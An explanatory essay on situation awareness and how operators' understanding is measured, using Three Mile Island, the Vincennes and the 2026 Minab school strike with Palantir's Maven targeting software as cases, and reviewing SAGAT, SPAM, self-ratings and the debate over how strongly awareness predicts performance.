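Accounts still differ on what the planners of the Minab strike believed they were hitting. Most reports say that a label marking the building as a naval facility had not been corrected. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. In September 2026, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found that the United States had relied, without adequate verification, on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site,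 according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, in breach of the laws of war, which require attackers to verify their targets. The US State Department rejected the findings. If the mission is right, somebody in the chain knew that the picture was doubtful, and blaming "outdated data" understates the fault.

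The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the report its investigators submitted in April 2026. It had not done so by late September, so nearly everything known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree about the stale database entry but have said less about who approved the target.

### Did AI cause the Minab error?

Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data into one view for targeting and command. The system includes a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Before the war, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review.

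The officials who described the preliminary findings in March blamed the strike on ordinary human error. They thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, although many critics suspected that an AI system had chosen the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports the same view from former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that the people who compile target lists missed the changes at the site or failed to record them. The site was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. The AI system that Central Command was using did not prevent the mistake, though Albergotti may be right about AI systems in general.

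Other reporting gives the software a larger role. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg's account in the Los Angeles Times says the school was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. People had made the original error, but the software then helped to give the school a high priority and sped up the process in which somebody might have questioned its classification.

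Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why they expected this. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. They also said that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

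If Bloomberg's sources are right, the reviewers made much the same mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island, who took an unlit lamp to mean that the valve was closed. Reviewers who believed that Maven checked the age of its data would have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data were current, even though nothing had checked them. Their misunderstanding of the system would have given them a false belief about the place. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. So such a check was feasible, although this does not establish who should have asked for it.

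Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old by AI standards, and they have little bearing on Minab, where nobody needed software to find a fixed building already in the database.

In 2019, US forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, describes how Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle near the raid that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the three men inside. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released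 the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle that the commander might otherwise never have known about, but he also needed to know who was in it. The detection improved his perception but not his understanding, and may have left the three men worse off than if nobody had seen them.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced harm to civilians. According to the article's headline, harm increased. But the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms assisted, so it is impossible to tell how much of any increase was due to the software rather than to other changes in the campaign.

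### Which errors are most common?

Disasters, though thoroughly investigated, are poor evidence of what usually goes wrong. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley studied more ordinary failures in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They took 143 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about their own mishaps, and sorted the errors by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

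| Level | Share of errors | Causes listed in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.3% | The information was missing, hard to detect, overlooked, misread, or noticed and then forgotten |
| Comprehension | 20.3% | The person had a poor mental model of the situation, used the wrong one, or relied too much on what is normally true |
| Projection | 3.4% | The person had a poor mental model of how things would develop, or assumed that a present trend would continue |

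The most common cause, at about 35% of all the errors, was that the person did not notice available information.

The study classifies 76% of awareness failures as failures to perceive, a figure people often cite, but this category includes both facts that no instrument displayed and facts that were on the screen while the pilot looked elsewhere. These need different remedies, as do the port's incomplete map and the overlooked toolbox, so anyone using the study to decide what to fix needs the breakdown within the first row more than the total.

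The shares also depend on who reports and on how errors are counted. Reports to NASA are voluntary, and people can only report mistakes that they discovered and survived. A pilot who misunderstood the situation but had no trouble as a result may never learn of the mistake. The share for projection is low partly because of how errors are counted. Someone who never saw the other aircraft cannot mispredict its path, so the failure counts as one of perception.

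Each of the three disasters spans more than one row. At Three Mile Island, the panel did not show the valve's position, which is an error of perception, but the damage came from a wrong mental model of what the pressurizer level meant. The crew of the Vincennes misread an aircraft's altitude because they had already misunderstood what kind of aircraft it was. At Minab, the reviewers relied on the description of the building that had always been in the database, which is the third cause in the comprehension row, while the fact that would have corrected them was in a system they did not consult. In the last two cases, people first settled on what the situation meant, and that determined what they noticed, which is the reverse of the order of the levels.

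### Authority without the decisive fact

In all three cases, people had the authority to decide and the means to act. The operators in Pennsylvania could have shut off the leaking line at any time. Captain Rogers could have held his fire. American commanders could have taken the school off the list, and military experts told Albergotti that the commanders would have done so if anyone had identified it. Each lacked a simple fact: the operators did not know the valve was open, Rogers did not know the plane was an airliner, and the commanders did not know the building was a school.

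More time would not reliably have supplied the missing fact. Rogers had less than four minutes, the operators had more than two hours, and the American targeting system had about seven years after the analyst's remarks. In each case the fact, or strong evidence for it, was already in the organisation, on a temperature gauge, on a small readout or in an analyst's file. It did not reach the person deciding, or did not persuade them, because they were already confident and saw little reason to look further.

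The more wrongly certain the port operator is that a lane is empty, the less reason she sees to check it, and the more a check would be worth. She loses 200 points if a truck enters an occupied lane. Suppose she believes the chance of a bystander is 1 in 1,000 and so approves every truck. She would then value a perfect camera at 0.2 points per truck, and she might sensibly skip looking at it if that took effort. If the chance is really 1 in 10, the camera is worth 20 points per truck, a hundred times her estimate.

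## How is an operator's understanding of the situation measured?

Asking operators how well they understand a situation is a weak test, because a wrong understanding can feel as clear as a right one. Captain Rogers, for example, would probably have said as he fired that he understood the situation. Testers learn more by comparing what an operator believes with what is true. To tell whether the operator misread the system's information or the information itself was wrong, they also have to check that information against the actual environment. Research on situation awareness mostly skips this step.

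### Checking the map

A surveyor could check the port's map by walking the yard at random times and comparing what is there with what the operator's screen showed at that moment.

The easiest thing to measure is the age of the data, which is the time since what the screen shows was last observed. If a truck is travelling at 5 metres per second, a four-second-old map shows it 20 metres from where it is now. The distance between an object's actual position and its position on the map is called the position error. Average error can hide the worst cases. If nine trucks are one metre out and the tenth is 50 metres out, the average is 5.9 metres. The operator needs to know how often the error is large enough to make the map show a truck in the wrong lane.

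Objects missing from the map are harder to find than false ones. To find false objects, the surveyor can look in the yard for each item on the map. That would never turn up the mechanic, because he is not on the map. To find what the map leaves out, she has to search the yard and check whether each thing she finds is on the map. An auditor who checks a database by sampling its entries will miss every omission for the same reason.

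The database entry for the school in Minab would have passed most of these checks, because it gave the correct location of a real building, although the label was outdated. A survey therefore also has to record what each object is and when somebody last confirmed it.

Organisations that run air traffic services in Britain must by law check their surveillance data. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Surveillance data performance requirements*, they must set standards for the data's accuracy, availability, integrity, continuity and timeliness, then verify that their systems meet them. The tests must include horizontal position error. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, ties its own standard to how controllers use the data. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* describes requirements for controllers who keep aircraft 3 or 5 nautical miles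 apart. EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* (2026) invited comments on a draft second edition until 26 August.

Even with a good map, testers must choose how much to expect the operator to know. In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Richard Pew proposed two standards. Ideal awareness is everything that experts, with time to think or with hindsight, decide the operator needed to know. Obtainable awareness is the part of this that the operator could have acquired, given the available information and the limits of human attention and memory. Designers can narrow the gap between ideal and obtainable awareness, while training can narrow the gap between obtainable awareness and what the operator actually knows. A port operator who knew everything on her map would meet the second standard but not the first, so a test result means little unless the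 testers state which standard they used.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, brought together 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies. They found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, all designed for people, and sorted them into four families: questions with right and wrong answers, self-ratings, observer ratings, and recordings of signals from the body such as eye movements. The evidence for most of the tools is limited. The best-supported is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a questioning method that Endsley developed in the 1980s and that Moens and colleagues recommend as current best practice.

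Well before the test, analysts interview experienced operators about their goals, their decisions and what they need to know for each decision. They turn the answers into questions, or "queries", at all three levels of awareness. At the port, a perception query might be "Which lanes have people in them?" A comprehension query might be "Which truck is closest to breaking a safety rule?", and a projection query might be "Which trucks will reach an occupied lane within a minute?"

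After a few practice freezes, the operator works as usual in a simulator. At a random moment, at least three minutes in, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank. She has up to two minutes to answer perhaps 10 to 15 questions. If she is unsure, the tester encourages her to guess, because she would also rely on experience in real work. The simulation then resumes, and freezes again a few minutes later.

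Several of these rules keep operators from preparing for the queries. Operators who can predict a freeze will study the screen just before it. If every query is about people in lanes, they will watch the lanes and neglect the trucks, and a new display may seem to improve awareness when it has only shifted attention. Testers therefore draw the queries from everything the operator ought to know. They also blank the screens so that operators can't look up the answers.

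Testers score the answers by comparing them with the state of the simulation when it was frozen. If a computer cannot work out the correct answer, an expert who has seen all the information supplies it. Each answer is marked right or wrong, and a blank answer counts as wrong. A numerical answer is right if it falls within a tolerance. In Endsley's example, a pilot's answer for ground speed can be off by 10 miles per hour.

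Testers then calculate the percentage of correct answers for each query or each level. They should keep these scores separate because a combined score can hide changes. If a new display raised perception scores from 60% to 80% but lowered projection scores from 70% to 50%, the average would stay at 65% and the display would seem to have had no effect. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design had been enough in earlier studies. But with 30 independent answers, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points, so a small test can detect only large differences.

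Critics have long worried that freezing a simulation changes what the freeze is supposed to measure. In an experiment Endsley reported in Garland and Endsley, six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions. Before a third of the missions, the pilots were told that there would be no freeze. Before the rest, they were told that there might be one, and half of those missions were frozen. Neither the number of enemy aircraft they shot down nor the number of times they were shot down differed significantly between conditions.

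With only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Pew also pointed out that Endsley had trained all the pilots to answer queries, so they may have flown every mission expecting them. Steady performance also does not prove that the pilots' awareness was unchanged. Moens and colleagues repeat an objection by the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods that a question can prompt people to recall a fact or treat it as important. For example, an operator who has just been asked whether anyone is in lane 14 may well look there when her screen comes back on.

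### Timing the answer instead

Unlike SAGAT, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) can credit an operator who has forgotten a fact but knows where to find it. The simulation keeps running and the screens stay on. A signal alerts the operator to a waiting question, she accepts it when she has a moment, and the tester times her answer. A fast, correct answer suggests that she either knew the fact or knew where to look. SPAM's developers tested it on air traffic control instructors in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999). The instructors directed simulated traffic, and the researchers measured their awareness with SPAM, SAGAT, self-ratings and whether they caught errors planted in the scenarios.

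Operators choose when to answer SPAM questions, so the method tends to sample their quiet moments. A slow answer may mean that the operator was busy rather than unaware. The questions can also change how operators work. *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) tested people with no experience of air traffic control and found that the questions affected how they handled the traffic. The effect depended on whether the questions were about perception, comprehension or projection.

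*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the methods across 243 studies. One criterion was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between a good display and a poor one.

| Method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| SAGAT | 94% |
| Real-time probes (questions asked during the task, without a freeze) | 73% |
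| SPAM | 64% |

SPAM also harmed performance or added to workload in six of the 15 studies that checked. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any.

The 94% figure comes from the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Across all 152 studies in the calculation, including those with queries only at the end or with all the scores merged, sensitivity was 85.5%. A tester who plans to take shortcuts should expect a result closer to 85.5%. The comparison is also between different studies, so some of SAGAT's lead could come from experiments in which the differences were larger and easier to detect.

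Endsley invented SAGAT, the method with the higher reported sensitivity. Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for its validity came from her reviews, although many other researchers carried out the underlying studies. Researchers also often check new tools against SAGAT, which favours tools that share its assumptions. SAGAT is probably more sensitive than SPAM, since the gap is wide even at 85.5%, but an independent comparison of both methods in the same experiments would be more convincing. The two methods predicted people's performance about equally well.

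### Two operators with the same score

The percentage of right answers doesn't show which kind of mistake an operator tends to make, and this matters for control. Suppose a tester freezes the port simulation and reads out ten true statements and ten false ones. Operator A accepts nine of the true statements and four of the false ones, while Operator B accepts seven of the true ones and two of the false ones. Both judge 15 of the 20 correctly, a score of 75%.

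This score combines how well a person can tell two states of the world apart with how readily they give one answer rather than the other. Signal detection theory separates the two (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, applied the theory to true and false statements about a situation.

The theory assumes that each statement feels more or less true to the operator, and that she accepts those that feel true enough. True statements feel truer on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. To calculate it, the tester converts each acceptance rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and subtracts one from the other. For operator A, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25, so

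d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53.

The measure of bias, c, is the average of the two z-scores with the sign reversed. A negative value means the person leans towards accepting statements, and a positive value means they lean towards rejecting them.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False statements accepted | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share judged correctly | 75% | 75% |
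| Ability to tell true from false (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 (accepts readily) | 0.16 (slightly sceptical) |

A seems to know slightly more, but 20 statements are far too few to establish that. If A had accepted one more false statement, her d′ would have dropped to 1.28, below B's. The difference in bias is larger, but confirming it would also require a longer test.

The wording of the statements determines which bias is more dangerous. If they are like "lane 14 is clear", A's mistakes would send trucks into occupied lanes. If they are like "someone is in lane 14", the same habit would make her stop trucks when the lane is empty. A test should include both kinds, so that the tester can distinguish an operator who believes whatever she hears from one who tends to assume that lanes are empty.

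Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues developed the approach further in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)* (2017), which describes its use with firefighters, drivers and military commanders. They warn that d′ assumes the true and false statements vary equally in how true they feel. This assumption often fails, and they generally use an alternative that doesn't need it. They also note that a person can misunderstand a situation so badly that false statements seem truer than true ones. Someone who accepted two of the true statements and eight of the false ones would have a d′ of −1.68. Someone who knew nothing would score about zero, so a negative score is a sign of a mistaken belief, like that of the Vincennes crew members who were sure they were tracking a fighter.

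### Why self-ratings track confidence

Rating scales are cheaper than any of this. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the British researcher R. M. Taylor based on what aircrew said about situation awareness. After a task, people answer ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The form reproduced in Taylor (1989), in *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, asks, for example, how changeable and how complicated the situation was. The ten questions fall into three groups: how well the person understood the situation (U), how much attention it demanded (D) and how much attention they had to give it (S). The overall score is

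SA = U − (D − S).

Suppose the port operator uses a short version with one rating for each group. The evening is quiet and her map shows nothing unusual, so she gives 6 for understanding, 2 for demand and 6 for supply, which makes 6 − (2 − 6) = 10. But the mechanic is in the lane the whole time. If a camera then showed her the toolbox, the situation would demand more of her attention. If she raised her demand rating to 5 and left the others unchanged, her score would fall to 7, even though she had just learned the most important fact about the yard.

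Taylor defended the inclusion of demand and supply. He argued in Garland and Endsley that people keep their picture up to date by matching their attention to a changing situation, and that researchers who define awareness narrowly and then accept only evidence that fits the definition are arguing in a circle. This may justify measuring attention, but not adding it into the same score as understanding, because nobody can then tell whether a low total means that the operator understood little or was just busy.

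An operator may not know what she is missing, so her answer to the understanding question can report only how complete her picture feels, or in other words, how confident she is. Consistent with this, Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and scores on factual questions, while people's ratings of their own awareness did correlate with their confidence. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a task that went well, even if they succeeded by luck.

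Confidence is still worth measuring if testers compare it with what operators actually know. Edgar and colleagues ask people how confident they are in their answers, which gives a measure of perceived awareness to compare with actual awareness. If two operators know equally little, a self-rating alone would make the more confident one look better informed, although she is less likely to check.

### What observers can see

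Expert observers are less likely to share the operator's blind spots, especially if they can see more than she can. Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag, also in Garland and Endsley, collected ratings of 238 American F-15 pilots from supervisors, peers and the pilots themselves. The supervisors' and peers' ratings correlated at about 0.9 with each other, but the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with the others at only 0.45 to 0.57.

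Close agreement among raters doesn't show that they were judging awareness. Peers rated each pilot on both situation awareness and general ability as a fighter pilot, and the two ratings correlated at 0.98, so the peers barely distinguished between them. They may have been reporting each pilot's reputation. To check the ratings, Bell and Waag had 40 of the pilots fly simulated combat missions while two retired fighter pilots, who did not know the squadron ratings, judged their awareness. The retired pilots' judgements correlated with the squadron ratings at 0.56, which is too high to be a coincidence but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

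Hospitals use observer ratings more than anyone else, usually as part of a wider assessment that also covers skills such as communication. Moens and colleagues found that raters often agreed less about situation awareness than about the other skills, probably because they can't see it directly. An operator who silently notices the toolbox and decides the truck will pass it safely looks just like one who never noticed it.

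### Eyes and brains

Eye trackers record where a person looks, so they can show whether the port operator's gaze ever reached the toolbox. If it didn't, she almost certainly failed to perceive the toolbox, but she may also have looked at it and taken it for rubbish. Eye tracking therefore mainly measures perception, and not always reliably. In the meta-review, four of the ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation. Bright light, glasses and the person's workload can affect the readings.

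Recordings of brain activity might provide more information about comprehension. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two methods on people while they did several computer tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty, and while they only monitored automation. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track oxygen in the brain's blood. An EEG index of engagement, recorded from 29 people, predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers allowed for workload, difficulty and performance. The fNIRS signal, recorded from 24 people, did not correlate with awareness.

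The researchers could also use EEG to tell, with 76% accuracy, whether a person was doing the tasks or only monitoring. SAGAT scores were about half as high during monitoring. A supervisor at the port might one day get a warning that an operator's attention has lapsed. But the index measures engagement, and a person can be fully engaged and still misunderstand the situation, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The index cannot show which fact an operator is missing, and because the researchers checked it against SAGAT, it would need a separate test in settings where nobody can use SAGAT.

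### Outside the simulator

Among the tools whose setting Moens and colleagues could establish, 84% had been used in simulators and 48% in real life. Each method loses some advantage when it is used in real life instead of a simulator.

| Method | Use during real work | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the map | Possible wherever surveyors can reach the area or get independent data | What the operator made of the map |
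| SAGAT | Only if the work can safely stop | Awareness at moments too dangerous to interrupt |
| SPAM | Possible when the operator has time to spare | Awareness at the busiest moments |
| Self-ratings | Easy, once the work is over | Facts that people do not know they are missing |
| Observer ratings | Possible live or from recordings | Knowledge that does not affect behaviour |
| Eye tracking and EEG | Possible with calibration and a steady environment | Whether the person's understanding is correct |

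*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that SAGAT may be hard to use in real traffic, partly because it interrupts the operator. Two approaches partly avoid this problem. Endsley suggested questioning one pilot, with great caution, while another flies. Researchers have also filmed a real nuclear control room and paused the film to question viewers, but the viewers may not understand the situation as well as the plant's operators did, or in the same way.

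To score an operator's answers, testers also need to know the true situation. A simulator records the true position of every truck and person, but in the yard a tester may have only the operator's own map to check against. If the operator said that lane 14 was empty and the map agreed, the tester would mark her right even if someone was standing there. Simulator tests can hide the same problem if the display always matches the simulated world, because they then measure only how well operators read a correct map. To learn how operators cope with a wrong map, testers have to build errors into the display.

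Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, report that field tests of new military equipment rarely measure awareness objectively and rely mostly on surveys. They recommend adding a short exercise, lasting less than a day, in which testers control the facts of the situation and can pause to ask questions. They also propose using the reports that soldiers already send in reply to their commanders' requests for information. If testers know of 50 facts that a sensor operator should report, they can count how many she reports, how many of her reports are correct and how long each one takes. Nobody has validated this method yet. It would also miss anything she knew but did not report, and its scores would depend on the quality of the sensor as well as the operator's awareness.

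Testers can also plant an event that only an informed operator would react to. Pew describes a flight simulation in which a second aircraft, apparently heading for a parallel runway, swerved towards the runway where the pilot was about to land. The researchers timed the pilot's response. A port could run a similar test in its real yard by putting a dummy in a lane and sending in a truck at walking pace with a safety driver aboard. This would test the map and the operator together, so the port would have to ask a follow-up question to find out which had failed. The port would also need to run trials with an empty lane, since an operator who stopped every truck would pass the first test without knowing anything about the lane.

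## Do operators who understand the situation better perform better?

If control depends on situation awareness, operators who know more about a situation should handle it better. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by measuring people's awareness during a simulated task and checking whether those with higher scores performed better. On average they did, but the link is weaker than one would expect given the importance of the idea.

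Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means awareness predicts performance perfectly. Individual results could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60, so in some settings better-informed people may do slightly worse. A 2020 draft of the analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, had found a similar average of 0.24 in 492 results from 38 papers. The researchers concluded that training or equipment that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

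The correlation between awareness and performance is 0.26, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. If you picked two operators at random, the one with greater awareness would also perform better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Which results should count?

Endsley's 2021 review gave a much higher figure, reporting that awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that tested this, with an average correlation of 0.46. The averages for SAGAT and SPAM were similar, at 0.46 and 0.41.

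In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash and several co-authors blamed the difference on how Endsley had selected results. She gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant (so large that chance alone would rarely produce it), no matter how many others were not. She then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

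Most of the papers reported several correlations, and each gave another chance of a significant result. The typical study had 24 participants. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding a significant result with one test and a 79% chance of finding at least one with three. Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

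Averaging only the significant results also inflates the average. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant, so Endsley's method would exclude a study of that size that found a correlation of 0.26, the average in the larger analysis.

When the critics averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers Endsley had used, they got 0.29, and 92% of the individual results were below her average. Even 0.29 may be too high, because the researchers in 14 of the papers had evidently tested another 139 correlations without reporting figures for them, often because they were not significant.

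| Analysis | Results averaged | Average correlation | How often the better-informed of two people performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley, 2021 | Significant or nearly significant results only | 0.46 | 65% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, 2020 | All 241 reported results from 38 of the same papers | 0.29 | 59% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, 2022 | 678 results from 77 papers | 0.26 | 58% |

The percentages assume that awareness and performance both follow a normal curve.

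The criticism also applies to the finding that SAGAT detects expected differences in awareness more often than SPAM does. Endsley used a similar rule there, counting a study as a success if it found at least one expected difference. Researchers who analyse each SAGAT query separately have many chances to find one, so part of SAGAT's advantage might come from the number of tests.

Endsley was selective because not every kind of awareness should help with every kind of performance, so a study may measure awareness that is irrelevant to the performance it measures. At the port, knowing which truck has the lowest battery would not help the operator stop another truck from hitting a mechanic. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, made this objection to the work of Bakdash and his colleagues and repeated the 0.46 figure, but did not answer the criticism about selecting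 significant results.

Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify using the results to decide which pairs are relevant. A researcher who does that will find support for the theory in almost any dataset. To test Endsley's claim, researchers would need to name the relevant pairs before collecting the data and then report all of them, including those that show no relationship. Until somebody does this on a large scale, 0.26 is the better estimate of the average, though it may understate how much relevant knowledge helps.

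A newer review leaves the size of the effect unsettled. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a "moderate" positive association between awareness and performance. Researchers commonly use that word for correlations of around 0.3, which would fit the critics' figures better than Endsley's. Many of the review's 265 effect sizes concern seven possible influences on awareness, such as the type of task, rather than the link between awareness and performance.

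### How knowledge can be necessary but predict little

Awareness can be important even when it correlates only weakly with performance. Suppose 100 port operators take the same test, in which a truck approaches a hidden mechanic. The camera shows the mechanic's toolbox, and 95 of the operators realise that somebody is there. Of those 95, 57 stop the truck in time. The other 38 react too slowly, press the wrong button or wrongly expect the truck to brake by itself. The five who don't know about the mechanic all let the truck continue.

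| | Stopped the truck in time | Did not stop it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the mechanic | 57 | 38 |
| Did not know | 0 | 5 |

Every operator who stopped the truck in this test knew about the mechanic, but the correlation between knowing and stopping it was only 0.26. The correlation was low because nearly all the operators knew, including most of those who failed. If a worse camera had left half the operators unaware, and 60% of the rest had still stopped the truck, the correlation would have been 0.65, even though knowing would have been no more necessary than before.

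Simulator studies may often resemble the first version of the test. Participants usually get a working display and some practice, so many will know enough to do the task. Differences in their performance are then more likely to come from speed, skill or luck. Moens and colleagues describe a review of sports research in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because athletes also need physical ability.

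The choice of questions can also hide the link between understanding and performance. Suppose half the operators know about the mechanic, as with the worse camera, but the researchers also ask 11 other questions. Half the operators get each of these right, and the answers are unrelated to one another and to whether the operators stop the truck. The correlation between total score and success falls from 0.65 to 0.19, even though the test still includes the question about the mechanic. Without that question, the correlation would be zero.

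Random error also weakens correlations. People may score well or badly by chance when they answer a dozen questions in one short simulation, or when their performance is judged on a single emergency. If half the variation in each score were random error, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.52. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, similarly suggest that the correlation might approach 0.50 under ideal conditions, such as having each person repeat the task many times.

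These explanations show that the data are compatible with a strong link in particular cases, but they do not prove that one exists. Researchers could also use them to excuse any disappointing result. To test for such a link, researchers would have to vary whether people can learn a decisive fact and see how their decisions change.

The warning that better awareness may not improve performance also holds. In the first test, a perfect display would inform the remaining five operators, and if 60% of them stopped the truck, three more trucks would stop. Training that raised the success rate of the 95 who already knew from 60% to 80% would stop 19 more. The importance of awareness therefore would not make a better display the best use of the port's money. With the worse camera, the display would be the better purchase, because operators could stop 30 more trucks with a perfect one.

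### Correlation and cause

Even a strong correlation would not show that awareness caused better performance. Experienced operators probably know more about the yard and also handle the controls better. Operators who are good at the task may also have more time to look around, so their performance improves their awareness. Either explanation would produce a positive correlation even if knowing more did not change what operators did.

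A test's ability to predict performance is poor evidence that it measures knowledge. De Winter and Eisma note that in the Bakdash analysis, a person's answer to a single question about their own awareness predicted performance about as well as more elaborate tests such as SAGAT. But self-ratings mostly don't match scores on factual questions, so a measure of confidence can predict performance as well as a measure of knowledge does.

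De Winter and Eisma add that self-report measures of almost anything, including workload and self-confidence, usually have correlations with performance of 0.2 to 0.5. They want researchers to show that low situation awareness differs from being distracted, being forgetful or believing one could have done better. In an earlier article, *Ergonomics & Human factors* (2024), they accepted testing whether an operator understands the surroundings but objected to treating the scores as evidence of a single psychological entity.

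### A label that explains nothing?

Doubts about whether situation awareness exists as an entity are much older than the meta-analyses. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* recounts Sarter and Woods's complaint in the 1990s that people used the phrase everywhere without an agreed definition. In 1995 they called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". On this view, an operator who misses the toolbox has a problem with attention, one who forgets it has a problem with memory, and saying that either lacks situation awareness adds nothing.

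Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the term also leads to circular explanations. His 2015 paper on the subject, as described in Flight Safety Australia's *Human and other factors*, borrows an example from the psychologist John Flach. An investigator says that a pilot lost situation awareness because he was complacent. Asked how she knows this, she replies that he lost situation awareness. Dekker argues that the phrase has become a new way to assign blame, and that practitioners now face the accusation in investigations, court cases and inquests.

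This is a serious problem for research that works backward from accidents. A review of more than 200 aviation mishaps, which *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* also cites, identified lack of situation awareness as the leading cause. But reviewers who know that a plane hit a mountain can nearly always find something the pilot should have known. If they count the crash itself as evidence that the pilot lacked awareness, their finding that lack of awareness caused the crash is true by definition.

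A test given before the outcome avoids this circularity. If the port operator says that lane 14 is empty, a tester can check the lane without waiting to see what the truck does. The weak correlations are also evidence that these tests don't merely measure performance, because a test that did would correlate with performance almost perfectly. So critics can't easily argue that the same test is both circular and a poor predictor.

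Checking the lane also helps with the complaint about labels, because the accuracy of an operator's belief depends on who is in the lane, while attention, memory and workload are facts about the operator. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness in 2008 partly by documenting how it differs from attention, memory, workload and making a decision. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, again separated awareness from decision, choice and action. This distinction is useful for understanding the 38 operators who failed to stop the truck. If researchers treated every bad outcome as a failure of awareness, they would give those operators a better map, even though the operators already knew about the mechanic.

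Sarter and Woods are still right that the label "situation awareness" does not explain why somebody was wrong. Saying that the commanders lacked it explains little about the strike on the school in Minab. It is much more useful to know that the analyst's remarks never reached the target database, and an investigator can describe that failure without using the term.

### Does awareness belong to people or to systems?

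Other critics accept the concept but disagree with Endsley about where situation awareness resides. In *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, Neville Stanton and colleagues write that psychologists have usually placed it in people's minds, and engineers in the displays and objects that people use. Stanton and colleagues place it in the interaction between the two, a view known as distributed situation awareness.

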